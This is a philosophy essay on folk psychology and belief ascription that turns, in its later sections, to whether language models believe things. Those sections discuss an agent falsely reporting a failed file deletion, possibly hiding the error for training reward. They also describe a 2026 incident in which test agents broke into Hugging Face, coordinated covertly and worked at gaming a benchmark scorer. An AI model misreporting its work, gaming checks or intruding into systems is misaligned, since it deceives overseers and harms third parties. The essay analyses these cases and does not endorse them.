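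Finally, Anna phones her friend and says "I believe it's closed." The friend will probably answer "No, it isn't, they've had a power cut", which is about the café, not Anna. Anna was mostly saying, cautiously, that the café was closed, and she didn't need to build a profile of herself to say so. Richard Moran, whose theory Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas discuss in *Mental fact and mental fiction* (2022), holds that people can often find out what they believe by considering what they have reason to believe. To find out whether she believes the café is closed, Anna looks at its dark windows. The model view fits more naturally when people look back and ask, for instance, whether they had really believed all those years that a colleague liked them. They then use much the same evidence as anybody else would.

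Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, proposes that people make beliefs up and thereby bring them into existence. On her view, beliefs depend on the contents people ascribe to themselves. This would explain why it is so hard for Anna to be wrong when she says what she believes. But such a view also has to account for the many beliefs people seem to have without ever considering whether they have them.

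### Point molecules and perfect believers

If people keep the model, whether ascriptions are true and whether beliefs exist are separate questions, because a sentence can be true even if one of its nouns doesn't stand for a thing. "She did it for her brother's sake" is often true, but nobody thinks sakes exist. In *What we talk about when we talk about mental states*, Drayson (2021) describes fictionalists about the mind as suggesting that people can talk about beliefs and desires without committing themselves to such entities. Someone who thinks ascriptions are often literally true can also say this.

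The elements of a successful model needn't exist either. The ideal gas model treats molecules as points. No real molecule is a point, but the model is useful partly because real molecules take up so little of the space in a bottle. Crane and Farkas use a similar example, a model that treats real planets as equally dense throughout, though none is. Applying this to belief requires knowing which part of the folk-psychological model corresponds to the planet and which to the even density.

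For Crane and Farkas, what is real is a person's stream of consciousness and her Worldview, their term for the unconscious orientation to the world that underlies everything she is disposed to think, feel and do. In the model, a belief comes with a tidy set of dispositions. Somebody who believes that she is called Maja will answer to "Maja", write it on forms, and notice when a stranger calls a child by that name. Real people seldom have exactly that set. A hotel guest who has moved from the first floor to the seventh may know which floor she is staying on and still press the lift button for the first.

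One could reply that beliefs have always allowed for such lapses. Crane and Farkas don't object to this reply. If people count somebody with lapses as a believer, then some beliefs of the kind in the model exist, and the model is no worse for that. Similarly, economists wouldn't have to give up the model of the perfectly rational agent if a few people turned out to be perfectly rational.

### Patterns in what Anna does

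In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett asked which abstract objects people should take seriously. A centre of gravity is a point, not a physical part of an object, but engineers can't do without it. Dennett compared it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would contain every sock he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless. He thought beliefs are more like centres of gravity, because ascribing them lets people pick up patterns they would otherwise miss.

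On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if somebody can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing them. Suppose that a picture consists of 900 dots arranged in alternating black and white squares. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 binary digits. If nine of the dots are the wrong colour, one can state the rule and then list the nine exceptions, using ten digits to locate each, so the description takes 90 digits plus the rule. If half the dots are wrong, at random, the rule saves nothing and the pattern has gone. With an intermediate amount of noise, one observer may prefer a simple rule with many exceptions and another a complicated rule with few, and neither need be mistaken.

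"Anna believes the café is closed" is a short description in this sense. Anyone who accepts it can expect her to leave, warn her friend, and look surprised when somebody walks out with a cup of coffee. The ascription is right if it belongs to a set of ascriptions that captures what she does, with few enough exceptions to be worth using, and wrong if it leads people to expect things she doesn't do. Dennett accepts that two quite different sets might do equally well, and that there might then be no deeper fact about which gives her real beliefs. Like Godfrey-Smith, he therefore allows that some ascriptions are indeterminate, but he traces this to Anna's behaviour, while Godfrey-Smith traces it to speakers not having decided what they are claiming.

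### Causes of what Anna does

Egan thinks belief requires more than a pattern. On her minimal construal, the ascription is right if Anna has an inner state that has the content that the café is closed, typically results from things like seeing dark windows, and, together with her wish for coffee, makes her walk away. It doesn't matter what the state is made of or whether it is in one part of the brain. Egan says people who ascribe beliefs would not care if it were soul-stuff.

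Egan's evidence comes from how people talk and from psychology. People say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health, and Egan sees no reason to think that "because" means something different there than in "The fire started because the electrical system was overloaded". Social psychologists who study how people explain behaviour find that people treat beliefs as causes. Children can ascribe beliefs well by about age six, but Egan knows of no evidence that they have any opinion about how the brain stores beliefs. Godfrey-Smith could accept all this as a description of the construal people normally use when they want an explanation. But the evidence does show that this construal is very common, which makes it less plausible that most everyday explanations leave the matter open.

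Egan also replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument from networks. She says that something can be a separate cause in one science without corresponding to a separate item in the science below it. Her example is the sickle-cell gene, and she supposes that the structure that makes up the gene has no special importance in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because biochemists traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in haemoglobin in the 1950s. But Ramsey and colleagues need a reason to think that beliefs must be separate at both levels, and Egan is right that they don't give one.

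On her view folk psychology could still turn out to be false, though only in bizarre circumstances. Adapting a story by Christopher Peacocke, she imagines a robot that behaves exactly like a human being because Martians move its limbs and produce its speech by remote control. If the robot left the café, the neighbours could predict it as easily as they predict Anna, but nothing the robot believed would have caused it to leave. To show that ordinary people care about this difference, she points out that a court wouldn't convict a man of murder if he killed somebody while under a hypnotist's complete control. This is weaker evidence than she needs, because the court decides only that the killing wasn't the man's own intentional act, and he may well still have had beliefs.

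### Models of Anna's outlook

Crane (2015), in *The Mental States of Persons and their Brains*, argued that when we ascribe a belief, we use a proposition to model part of someone's outlook. Philosophers often say that a believer stands in a relation to a proposition, and then wonder how a brain could be related to an abstract object. Crane agrees that the relation exists but thinks that we put people into it when we describe them. We understand fairly well how propositions are related to one another, so we use them to make sense of something we understand less well, as Rutherford used the solar system to picture the atom. For example, "The café on the corner is closed" implies that something on the corner is closed, so if we ascribe the first belief to Anna, we expect her to hold the second too. If she doesn't, we revise the model.

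Crane concludes from this that we needn't settle the dispute among philosophers over whether propositions are sets of possible situations, structures made up of real objects and their properties, or something finer-grained, because each kind can be a good partial model of belief. He also concludes that we needn't find the one sentence that gives the exact content of a belief. When a small child says that Daddy is a doctor, it can be true that she believes it, even though she has only a hazy idea of what doctors do. On this account, "Anna believes the café is closed" is right if it picks out a real feature of how she sees things, even if she has never considered whether the café is closed for the morning or for good. Crane calls this a robust realism. There is a fact about what a person believes, but it is often too complicated for one sentence.

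Crane and Farkas go further in their later chapter, using the example of Maja, a doctor in a country whose politics and hospitals are getting worse. Two friends, Ali and Sofia, are about to emigrate and wonder whether she wants to leave as well. Ali thinks she wants to stay, although much about her life dissatisfies her. Sofia thinks she wants to go but is too anxious about the upheaval. Crane and Farkas say that both friends are offering simplified models of Maja's Worldview, in which some dispositions suggest that she wants to go and others that she doesn't. Each model may help explain some of what she does, and one may prove more useful in the end. Someone who takes desires to be as real as stones will instead say that only one friend can be right.

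Crane and Farkas contrast this with Eric Schwitzgebel's view, on which to believe or want something is just to have suitable dispositions to act, think and feel. Schwitzgebel would probably call Maja an in-between case, and say it is a mistake either to say that she wants to leave or to say flatly that she doesn't. Crane and Farkas think that we may ascribe the desire as long as we have a plausible model to back it up. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that many of the desires and beliefs people usefully ascribe aren't real, because nobody has the dispositions that come with them. If that claim is right, Sofia's remark is false even though it is a good model. Schwitzgebel's verdict seems more natural for Maja, but he can't say that Sofia's remark is any better than a random guess unless he too distinguishes what is useful from what is true.

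Maja then asks herself the question. She remembers that she envied her friends when she heard their news and that she has been looking at job advertisements abroad, and she realizes that she wants to leave. According to Crane and Farkas, she has interpreted herself much as Ali and Sofia interpreted her, except that her description changes what it describes. Considering the question strengthens some of her preferences, weakens others and leaves a memory of the answer. She can also be wrong, for example if she is merely impressed by Sofia's choices.

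One could object that Maja's dispositions already settled the answer she would reach, so the fact was there all along. They reply that she is free to stress some considerations and play down others, which makes their account depend on a view about free will. Someone who thinks these choices also follow from her dispositions will say there was a fact about what she would conclude, though not necessarily about what she wanted.

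Anna's belief about the café is an easier case than a belief about a career. If she saw the dark windows, told her friend and went elsewhere, she has nearly all the dispositions that the ascription requires, and Crane and Farkas could count her belief among those that exist.

### Pretending that there is an inner world

Adam Toon doesn't think any beliefs exist in this way. In *Defending mental fictionalism* (2025), a summary of his book *Mind as Metaphor*, he argues that the concept of the mind is basically a metaphor. People take something from the outer world, especially spoken and written language, and talk as if the same sort of thing went on inside a person. Anna's neighbours talk as if she had a note in her head that read "café closed", like one she could have put on her fridge. Toon thinks no inner world contains such a note, but talking this way helps them make sense of what she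 does. In his earlier retelling of Sellars's fable, Jones offers his neighbours a useful story about inner speech instead of a theory.

For Toon, "Anna believes the café is closed" is literally false because it describes something that doesn't exist, but it can be the right thing to say within the pretence. It is wrong within the pretence if she is pushing at the door with her purse in her hand. *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists* gives fictionalists a way to call such sentences true. Roughly, a sentence about the mind is true if it follows from the folk-psychological fiction, just as "Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true according to Conan Doyle's stories. But since nobody has written a story about Anna as Conan Doyle did about Holmes, facts about what she actually saw and did have to be added to the fiction before anything about her follows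 from it. These facts make the ascription better or worse than its rivals.

Fictionalism is attractive because it lets eliminativists deny that beliefs exist without asking anyone to stop talking about them. *Mental fictionalism* (2022) presents it as a way to reconcile arguments against the existence of beliefs, which can be fairly persuasive, with ordinary talk of beliefs, which it may be unacceptable to treat as a mistake. But only a creature with a mind seems able to pretend. To pretend that Anna has a note in her head, a neighbour has to imagine that she does. If all mental states belong to the fiction, so does his imagining, and his pretence exists only within some further pretence. Philosophers have called this problem cognitive collapse, or mental suicide.

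Toon can reply that the outer world isn't part of the fiction. When children agree that tree stumps are bears, anybody can see the rules of their game in how they behave. They run away from stumps but not from bushes, and they correct a child who tries to sit on a stump. Perhaps pretending about minds also means taking part in a practice with public rules, and doesn't require a private state of imagining. *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025) develops Toon's proposal in this direction, as a shared practice that becomes part of people's habits and surroundings.

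The reply depends on where public language gets its meaning. If "the café is closed" gets its meaning from speakers' beliefs and intentions, as Grice thought, then the public language that Toon relies on depends on mental states that he has declared fictional. He needs an account of meaning in terms of what people publicly do with words. Such accounts exist, but they are as controversial as fictionalism. Crane and Farkas avoid the problem more easily. They count conscious thoughts as real, so Ali's conscious act of ascribing a desire to Maja doesn't need anyone to interpret it. They think Dennett's view faces a similar objection, because on his view interpreting somebody is itself a propositional attitude.

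*From monkeys to infants* reviews evidence from animals and infants as a different challenge to the claim that people predict one another through a shared fiction instead of an ability to track mental states. If monkeys or babies who can't speak keep track of what others have seen, they can't be doing it with a metaphor drawn from language. Toon could say that they have a simpler skill, such as following what others look at, and that the fiction begins later. In the large study by Schuwerk and colleagues, toddlers failed to take account of what an agent knew, which makes this answer easier to defend for human infants than it would have been ten years ago.

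### Neurons and ideal gases

Scientists also ascribe something like knowledge to brains. The psychologist Chris Frith wrote that the brain has a simple rule built into it, that light comes from above, and uses it to decide whether a shaded disc is a bump or a hollow. Crane defends such talk as modelling. The theorist notices that the brain moves from one state to the next much as a person reasoning from the rule would, and uses the rule to keep track of these changes. The rule needn't be written anywhere in the brain. It also doesn't follow that Anna believes that light comes from above, because a theorist who models her visual system isn't modelling her outlook.

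Michael Kirchhoff, in *The Idealized Mind* (2025), argues that all models of neural representation are idealized and have no counterpart in reality. One of his examples is the spike train, the series of electrical pulses that a neuron produces over time, which many neuroscientists regard as the unit of communication in the brain. To measure it, they present the same stimulus many times and average the results. Suppose that a neuron fires in 6 of 20 trials during a certain hundredth of a second. The average is 0.3 pulses in that interval, but on each trial the next neuron receives either one pulse or none. Only the scientists have access to the average, so Kirchhoff concludes that they are the receivers of the spike train.

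In his *Author's Reply to Frances Egan*, Kirchhoff points out that chemists who use the ideal gas law don't claim that real gases have no forces between their molecules. He thinks neuroscientists and philosophers make this sort of mistake when they find that a neuron's firing varies with something in the world and conclude that the firing has that thing as its content.

Kirchhoff sees a second difference from physics. A commentator on his *Intro to Michael Kirchhoff's: The Idealized Mind* objected that physicists know what friction is before they set it to zero, while nobody can say what neural representation would be without the idealization. Kirchhoff largely agreed. He thinks that without the idealization, no representation of any kind remains. He says he argued in *Idealization and Mental Fictionalism* (2025) that idealized models of neural representation fail to explain anything. He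 still allows that computational methods can be useful for modelling the brain, as long as nobody attributes the computations to the brain itself.

If he is right, neural representation is more like caloric than like a point molecule. But his point about averages doesn't show this by itself. A neuron that receives single pulses might still respond to how often they come, and neuroscientists could restate their claim in those terms. In the same exchange, Egan made a different objection, that the populations of neurons to which theorists assign contents must be real, whatever one says about the contents, since otherwise the theory would explain nothing. If she is right, the dispute is about whether the assigned contents add anything to a causal account of the neurons.

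Zoe Drayson, in *Challenging Kirchhoff on the Semantics of Models and Theories*, questions whether idealization makes a theory false. She says that models can be inaccurate, but it is theories that are true or false. If a theory is a family of models, it can be true even if most of them misrepresent their target, as long as one model, on one interpretation, represents it accurately. For example, a theory of gases that includes the ideal gas model could be true because it also includes a better one.

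This would help folk psychology if it is also a family of models. Most of the profiles that people could construct misrepresent Anna, but an eliminativist would have to show that all of them do. But the standard may be too easy to meet, because if a family is loose enough, somebody can always add a member that fits. A defender of phlogiston could have added a model in which burning bodies take in phlogiston from the air, without showing that the old theory was true. Drayson's condition is useful only if something limits which models belong to the family, and nobody has said what limits the folk-psychological family.

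Kirchhoff's *Author's Reply to Zoe Drayson* doesn't take up this point. He answers that she has overstated his view, since he denies truth and falsity only to the idealized parts of a model. His example is the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, which assumes an infinite population with random mating and no mutation, migration or selection. A gene variant that makes up 10 per cent of the copies in such a population will stay at 10 per cent in every later generation. In a real population of 50 people, chance alone will typically move the figure by about 3 percentage points in one generation, and in a population of 5,000 by about 0.3. Kirchhoff says that the infinite population is a mathematical tool, not a misrepresentation of real populations as infinite. It removes chance so that biologists can trace any remaining change to some other cause.

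Drayson asked how anybody could use the model to reason about real populations if this part of it represented nothing. She also argued that scientists couldn't learn anything from sentences without truth conditions, because such sentences would be meaningless. Kirchhoff replies that biologists can put the idealization after an "if" and work out what would follow. This describes their practice well, but it supports Drayson. "If the population were infinite, the share would stay at 10 per cent" makes sense only to somebody who understands what it would be for a population to be infinite, a condition that real populations fail to meet. The neighbour's "If she believes the café is closed, she will leave" also makes sense only if there are conditions that Anna might meet. Godfrey-Smith can accept this. He says that the conditions are often indefinite, and people can understand a sentence whose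 conditions are indefinite, such as "He's bald".

Kirchhoff's conclusion would count against ordinary belief only if believing something required neurons to represent it. Fodor thought it did, because he took a belief to be a relation to a symbol in the head. Dennett's and Crane's accounts don't require this, and in 1995 Egan left open how the brain realizes a belief. According to New Books Network's *Deflating Mental Representation*, her recent book treats ascriptions of content as glosses on neural mechanisms. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Toon already holds that there is nothing in Anna's head for the ascription to describe. Evidence of neural representation wouldn't settle the matter either. If researchers proved that neurons in Anna's visual system represent the direction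 of the light, her neighbours would still have to watch her to find out whether she thinks the café is closed.

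## What it means to say that a language model believes something

People talk about AI systems much as Anna's neighbours talk about her. They say that a chatbot thinks it is still last year, or that a coding assistant wants to rewrite the whole program. Most of these systems rely on a language model, a neural network trained to produce text by predicting how existing texts continue. The network has a vast number of weights, which are fixed after training. A chatbot uses the network to write one side of a conversation. An agent also runs commands on a computer, and the software around the network adds the results to the text it continues.

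Whether such a system has beliefs isn't yet a definite question. On Godfrey-Smith's account, people can apply the folk-psychological model to a neighbour, a dog or a nation without meaning the same thing each time. Someone who applies it to a language model leaves at least four things open:

- Which target does she mean: the trained network, one running conversation, or the character that the network portrays in it, such as a helpful assistant?
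- Which version of the model is she using? It could have plain belief, degrees of belief, or belief without the feelings that usually go with it in people.
- How does she construe it? She may want only a predictor, or she may think that something inside the system corresponds to the belief.
- What is her purpose?

When we say that a person believes something, it is rarely unclear who the believer is, because each body normally comes with one outlook. *The Artificial Self* argues that there are many coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI system's identity. Suppose a company runs two agents at once on the same network. One has just received confirmation that a file is gone, and the other has just opened a copy of the file that nobody told it to delete. If the network were the believer, it would believe both that the file exists and that it doesn't. So a belief about this file has to belong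 to a conversation or to a character in it. The belief that Paris is the capital of France could belong to the network, since the information is in the weights and is available in every conversation. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) similarly suggests that a network's weights would encode its lasting beliefs, and that its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a particular text, would encode its active judgements.

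### One sentence from two people

An agent is tidying up a company's server. It runs a command to delete an old customer file, but the command fails because another program has locked the file. The agent's next message lists the file as deleted. A programmer who is watching says, "The agent believes the file was deleted."

He wants to know what the agent will do next. He expects it to save a new file under the old name and announce that the work is finished, without repeating the command. The target of his folk-psychological model is this conversation, and he uses the model for prediction. If he pastes in the error message and the agent deletes the file properly, the ascription has served his purpose. If he starts a new conversation, he will stop ascribing the belief, because the new conversation contains nothing about the file.

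He will usually need only the plain notion of belief. If the agent writes that the file "should" now be gone, he may switch to degrees of belief. He may then expect the agent to check that the file is gone if it seems unsure and a failed deletion would cause serious problems.

A month later, thieves find the file and steal the customers' details. An investigator reads the transcript and says the same sentence, "The agent believed the file was deleted." She already knows what the agent did. She wants to know why it made a false report, and there are at least three possible explanations:

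- The network took the deletion to have worked, and the report passed this on. The agent made an honest mistake.
- The network registered the error, but the report concealed it, perhaps because reports of finished work had earned higher scores in training.
- The report didn't depend on the result of the command at all. Reports of this sort usually list whatever the user asked for, and so did this one.

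The programmer's predictions could come true in all three cases, but the investigator's sentence is right only for the honest mistake. She therefore needs a stronger construal, one that requires something in the system to have carried the information that the file was gone and to have helped produce the report.

Unlike people who investigate human accidents, she can run the conversation again with a different result from the command. If the report stays the same whatever the result, it probably never depended on what happened to the file. But the test can be hard to interpret. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that changing the text may change what a language model believes, but may also start a role play or give the model a reason to mislead. She could also ask researchers to look inside the network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic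 Needs Behavior* describes a common way to do this, which is to check whether some inner state functions as a belief, a desire or an intention.

### What the Hugging Face agents were after

Investigators faced this problem in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, investigated, and METR published the report in August. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200. They were supposed to work separately, but they communicated over an unauthorised message board.

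OpenAI had said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded instead that the agents were trying to understand how ExploitGym's scorer, the program that marked their attempts, worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. These two psychological profiles of the same conduct lead to different expectations. Agents that wanted solutions should have lost interest once they no longer needed them, while agents that wanted to know what the scorer would accept had reason to continue. Greenblatt reports that the agents had a cheat for the whole benchmark within four hours and then worked for days on getting the scorer to accept cheats. This fits METR's profile better, and we can see this without knowing anything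 about the network.

Still, "the agents wanted to understand the scorer" describes a group. According to noze, about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes one agent that refused. It wrote that another agent was probably behind a suspicious account and might be trying to get at hidden records, and it called this malicious. So the motive METR reconstructed may describe most of the participants but not every agent on the network.

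METR's purpose also affects the target. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to ask what "motives" drove such misbehaviour and how those motives arose from training and deployment. A motive that comes from training has to be a tendency of the trained network that appears in many conversations, not just one conversation in July, and the evidence for it has to come from many conversations too.

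METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond what its user intended, and by what it did to avoid detection. Anyone who fills in the chart has to decide what the agent knew, because an agent that misread its instructions should score lower than one that understood and disregarded them. On a weak construal, an agent may count as knowing its limits if it was given them and acted differently when they changed. On a strong construal, the investigators would need evidence about what happened inside the network, and a transcript gives them only part of that evidence. They also couldn't assume the transcripts were genuine, since noze reports that 7 per cent of those they examined were spoofed.

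### Full believers, quasi-believers and props

Philosophers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs often have different targets or construals in mind.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ascribe the most mental states to chatbots. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe, desire and wonder, and whose language reflects underlying mental states. They argue that observers make sense of a chatbot by ascribing many attitudes and abilities to it together. On the model view, their argument shows that folk psychology works well on chatbots when people apply it as a whole, which is a good reason to use it to predict what chatbots will do. The claim that mental states underlie a chatbot's language is a strong construal of the model and needs further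 evidence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, make an equally strong demand. They argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models can't plausibly have intentions of the right kind. If they are right, the agent's report about the file had no literal meaning and so wasn't even false, but the programmer would still be right to expect the agent to move on to its next task.

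The computer scientist Murray Shanahan urges caution about saying that language models have beliefs. He points out that people ordinarily ascribe beliefs to beings that interact with the world and can test what they believe against it, which a bare language model can't do. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan asks whether it could ever make sense to call conversational agents conscious, given that their behavior can look like mere role play. His caution about belief concerns the bare network more than the characters it portrays. It also applies less to an agent that can check a belief, for example by listing the files on a server and finding that one is still there.

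Chalmers has used both ends of the scale. His paper on propositional interpretability proposes a system for "thought logging" that would turn a complete description of what a network is computing into a list of its attitudes over time, which is a map of its inner states. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80 per cent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. He argues that safety researchers need such a log because it matters a great deal whether a system believes that a war has broken out or has a war as its goal, even though both attitudes involve the same proposition. He expects researchers to refine the ordinary categories of belief and desire, or to replace them with more precise ones.

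In the later *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers settles for much less, attributing only "quasi-beliefs" to the systems we talk to. Congdon (2025) quotes his definition in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, on which a system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, by an appropriate scheme, as that of a believer. Chalmers stipulates this definition and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He takes what we talk to to be the thread, a series of runs in which each takes over the record of the conversation from the one before. He rejects the trained network because it is only a set of numbers until a machine runs it, and any particular machine because a company may move a conversation from one to another. This doesn't contradict his earlier work, because someone who wants to catch dangerous goals needs the log, while someone who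 wants to say what a user is talking to may not.

Fictionalists about chatbots think that when we use folk psychology to describe a chatbot, we claim nothing about its inner states. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of make-believe in which the text is a prop, like tree stumps that children pretend are bears. Users can still learn from the conversation, as people learn about Victorian London from novels. This account fits a chatbot that plays a companion better than it fits an agent that deletes files. But a fictionalist can reply that the programmer is interested in the prop itself, so "The agent believes the file was deleted" is a short way of saying what is in the transcript and what commands will probably follow.

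Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a position between these and answer two common arguments against ascribing mental states to language models. One is that the models fail at slight variations of tasks they can do. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people also make strange mistakes without lacking the ability in question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", though they know that the Ark was Noah's. It is also hard to say which departures from human performance matter until one has decided which version of belief is at issue and how much of human belief it should include.

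The other argument is that a language model is "just predicting the next token", a token being a word or piece of a word. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this is true of everything the model writes, so it can explain any output afterwards but can't be used to predict a particular one. Telling the programmer that the agent only predicts tokens doesn't help him work out whether it will issue the command again. The explanation also doesn't obviously rule out one in terms of belief, any more than an account of Anna's neurons rules out explaining what she does by what she believes. Grzankowski and colleagues allow that it may rule out explanations in terms of consciousness, because a system that has learned from people's descriptions of experience could produce such descriptions without having any experiences.

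They ascribe a lean kind of belief called "F-belief", an inner state of the kind Fodor described. They hold that if a language model has such states, it has something genuinely mental, even if human belief involves more. This is a reduced version of the model under a fairly strong construal. It would help the investigator, who wants an inner state, but she would have to find one, whereas the programmer doesn't need this version.

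### A character with no player

Keeling and Street (2026) come close to applying the model view to language models. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, they describe users as building a "folk-psychological model" of the character they talk to and correcting it when the character surprises them. They take the character, not the network, to have the beliefs.

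They compare it with a character in a role-playing game. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict what the Queen will do by ascribing to her a wish for order at court, but he could do as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants to keep the game going and has ideas about how the Queen behaves. Thinking about Roberta would work better if she broke the rules and the two stopped to argue. The minds of the two players explain everything that could be explained by adding minds for their characters, so the Queen has no mind of her own.

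A chatbot's character would be in the same position if there were a Roberta behind it. Keeling and Street think there isn't. They cite early evidence from Marks and colleagues that a network trained to play an assistant produces text that makes no psychological sense when it is used outside such dialogues. Many runs, and sometimes different networks, may also contribute to one character. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued from this that the character is an illusion, since one conversation might move between data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas. Keeling and Street answer that the character exists in the conversation, and that its later states can depend on its earlier ones through the record of that conversation, even if a different machine produces the next reply.

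They then infer that the character plausibly has a mind. They rely on Dennett's idea that a system has mental states if ascribing them is the efficient way to predict it accurately, which they say they are assuming rather than defending. The model view is consistent with their description of what users do but doesn't support the inference. A user can have a good model of a character, correct it and rely on it without showing that the character has beliefs, just as an engineer can calculate with caloric although caloric doesn't exist. Their case also depends on there being no Roberta. If researchers found lasting aims in a network that explained what all its characters did, the better profile would be the network's, and the characters would be more like the Queen.

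### Thermostats and a volleyball

One objection is that if the model only has to predict well, thermostats have beliefs. A thermostat behaves as if it believed that the room was at 18 degrees and wanted it to be at 20. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita similarly argues that the view that having mental states is being interpretable as having them ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. Chalmers accepts something like this consequence for quasi-beliefs, which he calls "cheap". In a passage Congdon quotes, he says that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can be interpreted as believing that the flat has a certain shape.

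The objection doesn't distinguish between using the model and concluding that its elements exist. Anyone can apply the model to a thermostat, but doing so is pointless because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does. Keeling and Street make a similar point about Wilson, the volleyball with a painted face that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If two castaways separately tried to predict Wilson from the beliefs and wishes they attributed to him, nothing the ball did would make their predictions agree. By contrast, two users who disagree about whether a chatbot's character will refuse a request can make the request and find out.

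The same test rules out ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned people's remarks into questions by a few fixed rules. A user may feel that ELIZA wants to know more about him, but anyone who has the rules can use them to predict its replies better. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case. Its designer can predict it from the map and the cleaning routine, but its owner has never seen either and may do best by saying that it thinks there is a wall by the sofa. Whether the model is worth using therefore depends partly on what the person using it knows. That is acceptable for a tool, but it would be odd if what the vacuum cleaner believes depended on what its observer knows.

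So the objection is a good one against anyone who says that successful prediction is all there is to belief, but it has little force against someone who says only that the model is useful for a given target. This difference matters when reading the research. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), for instance, judges ascriptions of belief only by how well they predict, and acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

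### Sincerity, stability and concern

A more practical worry is that people developed the ordinary model to understand one another, and nobody has checked whether its expectations hold for language models. When Anna says she has locked the door, her neighbours infer that she thinks so, that she will still think so in an hour, and that she would be upset to find it open.

Inferring what she thinks from what she says is the same step that failed for the investigator. People sometimes lie, but they seldom say they did something without caring at all whether it is true. An agent might say that it deleted a file in just that way, and the programmer would not notice until someone needed the file to be gone.

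Stability fails more visibly. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps people predict the system, but finds that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals. Congdon says that if he tells a language model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and he concludes that the notion is of limited use. One can reply that no belief has changed, because the user has replaced one character with another, and an actor's beliefs don't change when he takes a new part. This is a fair reply, but it requires the user to notice when the character has changed. Someone who has spent an hour with the assistant gets no warning when a phrase in a document it has just read turns it into a different character.

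When people attribute beliefs to a language model, the inference they find hardest to resist is that it deserves concern. Congdon quotes Chalmers as saying that he has received hundreds of emails from people who regard a language model as at least a colleague. They often give the entity a name, such as "Aura", say that it has beliefs and projects of its own, and worry about its future. When the METR report appeared, a reader asked for the name of the agent that had refused to join the attack, so that people could honour it. Whether or not these people are right to care, an agent's belief about a file is no evidence that it can suffer or has a future to lose. The ordinary model groups beliefs with fears and hopes because they occur together in human beings.

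Users of language models could guard against these inferences as Sellars's Jones did, by adding a commentary to the model. The programmer might add that the agent will act on the belief for the rest of this conversation, that the belief won't survive into the next one, and that he doesn't know whether anything would bother the agent. Chalmers's prefix "quasi" is a very short commentary, which indicates that something may be missing but not which inferences to give up. If Godfrey-Smith is right that people mostly apply the model without any construal, they will mostly apply it to chatbots without a commentary too, and although the model view explains their mistaken inferences, it doesn't prevent them.

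### Dropping the model for one target

People can stop using the folk-psychological model for a target it fits badly. If the early evidence holds up, the text that networks produce outside dialogues is a reason to stop using it for the trained network, which people can describe in other ways, such as by what its makers trained it to do. They can still use the model for the character in a conversation, at least to predict the character's behavior, though an investigator may refuse to use it to explain a particular report. None of this affects whether Anna believes the café is closed.

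On the model view, the programmer claims that the agent resembles Anna in some respects, and he can be right about those even if it differs from her in most others. This is harder to say with a single theory of belief that is true or false. Suppose the theory includes the law that people who sincerely assert something go on believing it until they get evidence against it. If the theory applies to the agent, the agent's behaviour is a counterexample, so the theory is false or needs another "barring" clause. If it doesn't apply, the programmer's sentence is false, and the theorist has to explain why that sentence predicted the next command so well.

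A theorist can reply by restricting her theory to human beings and saying that talk of an agent's beliefs is only a manner of speaking, as she may already say about nations. Finding that a network has no beliefs then wouldn't refute her theory, since nobody supposed that everything has beliefs. But she must decide whether infants, dogs and perhaps the characters of chatbots have beliefs, and defend the same boundary for every purpose. The programmer and the investigator only have to say what each of them expects of this agent and check whether they were right, which they can do without agreeing on a boundary.

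## How well the belief model fits language models

Someone who says that a language model believes cakes bake at 350°F usually expects it to give the same answer when a user rewords the question, and to keep that answer when a user objects without a good reason. They also expect it to use the temperature when it writes a recipe or a program for an oven, and to express a level of confidence that fits the confidence it expresses in related claims. Each expectation is a theoretical hypothesis, in Giere's sense, that the language model resembles a believer in one respect.

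Researchers have tested all four. Some looked only at what language models write and do, while others looked inside the network for a state that functions as a belief. The second approach requires a stronger construal of the belief model.

### Four conditions for an inner belief

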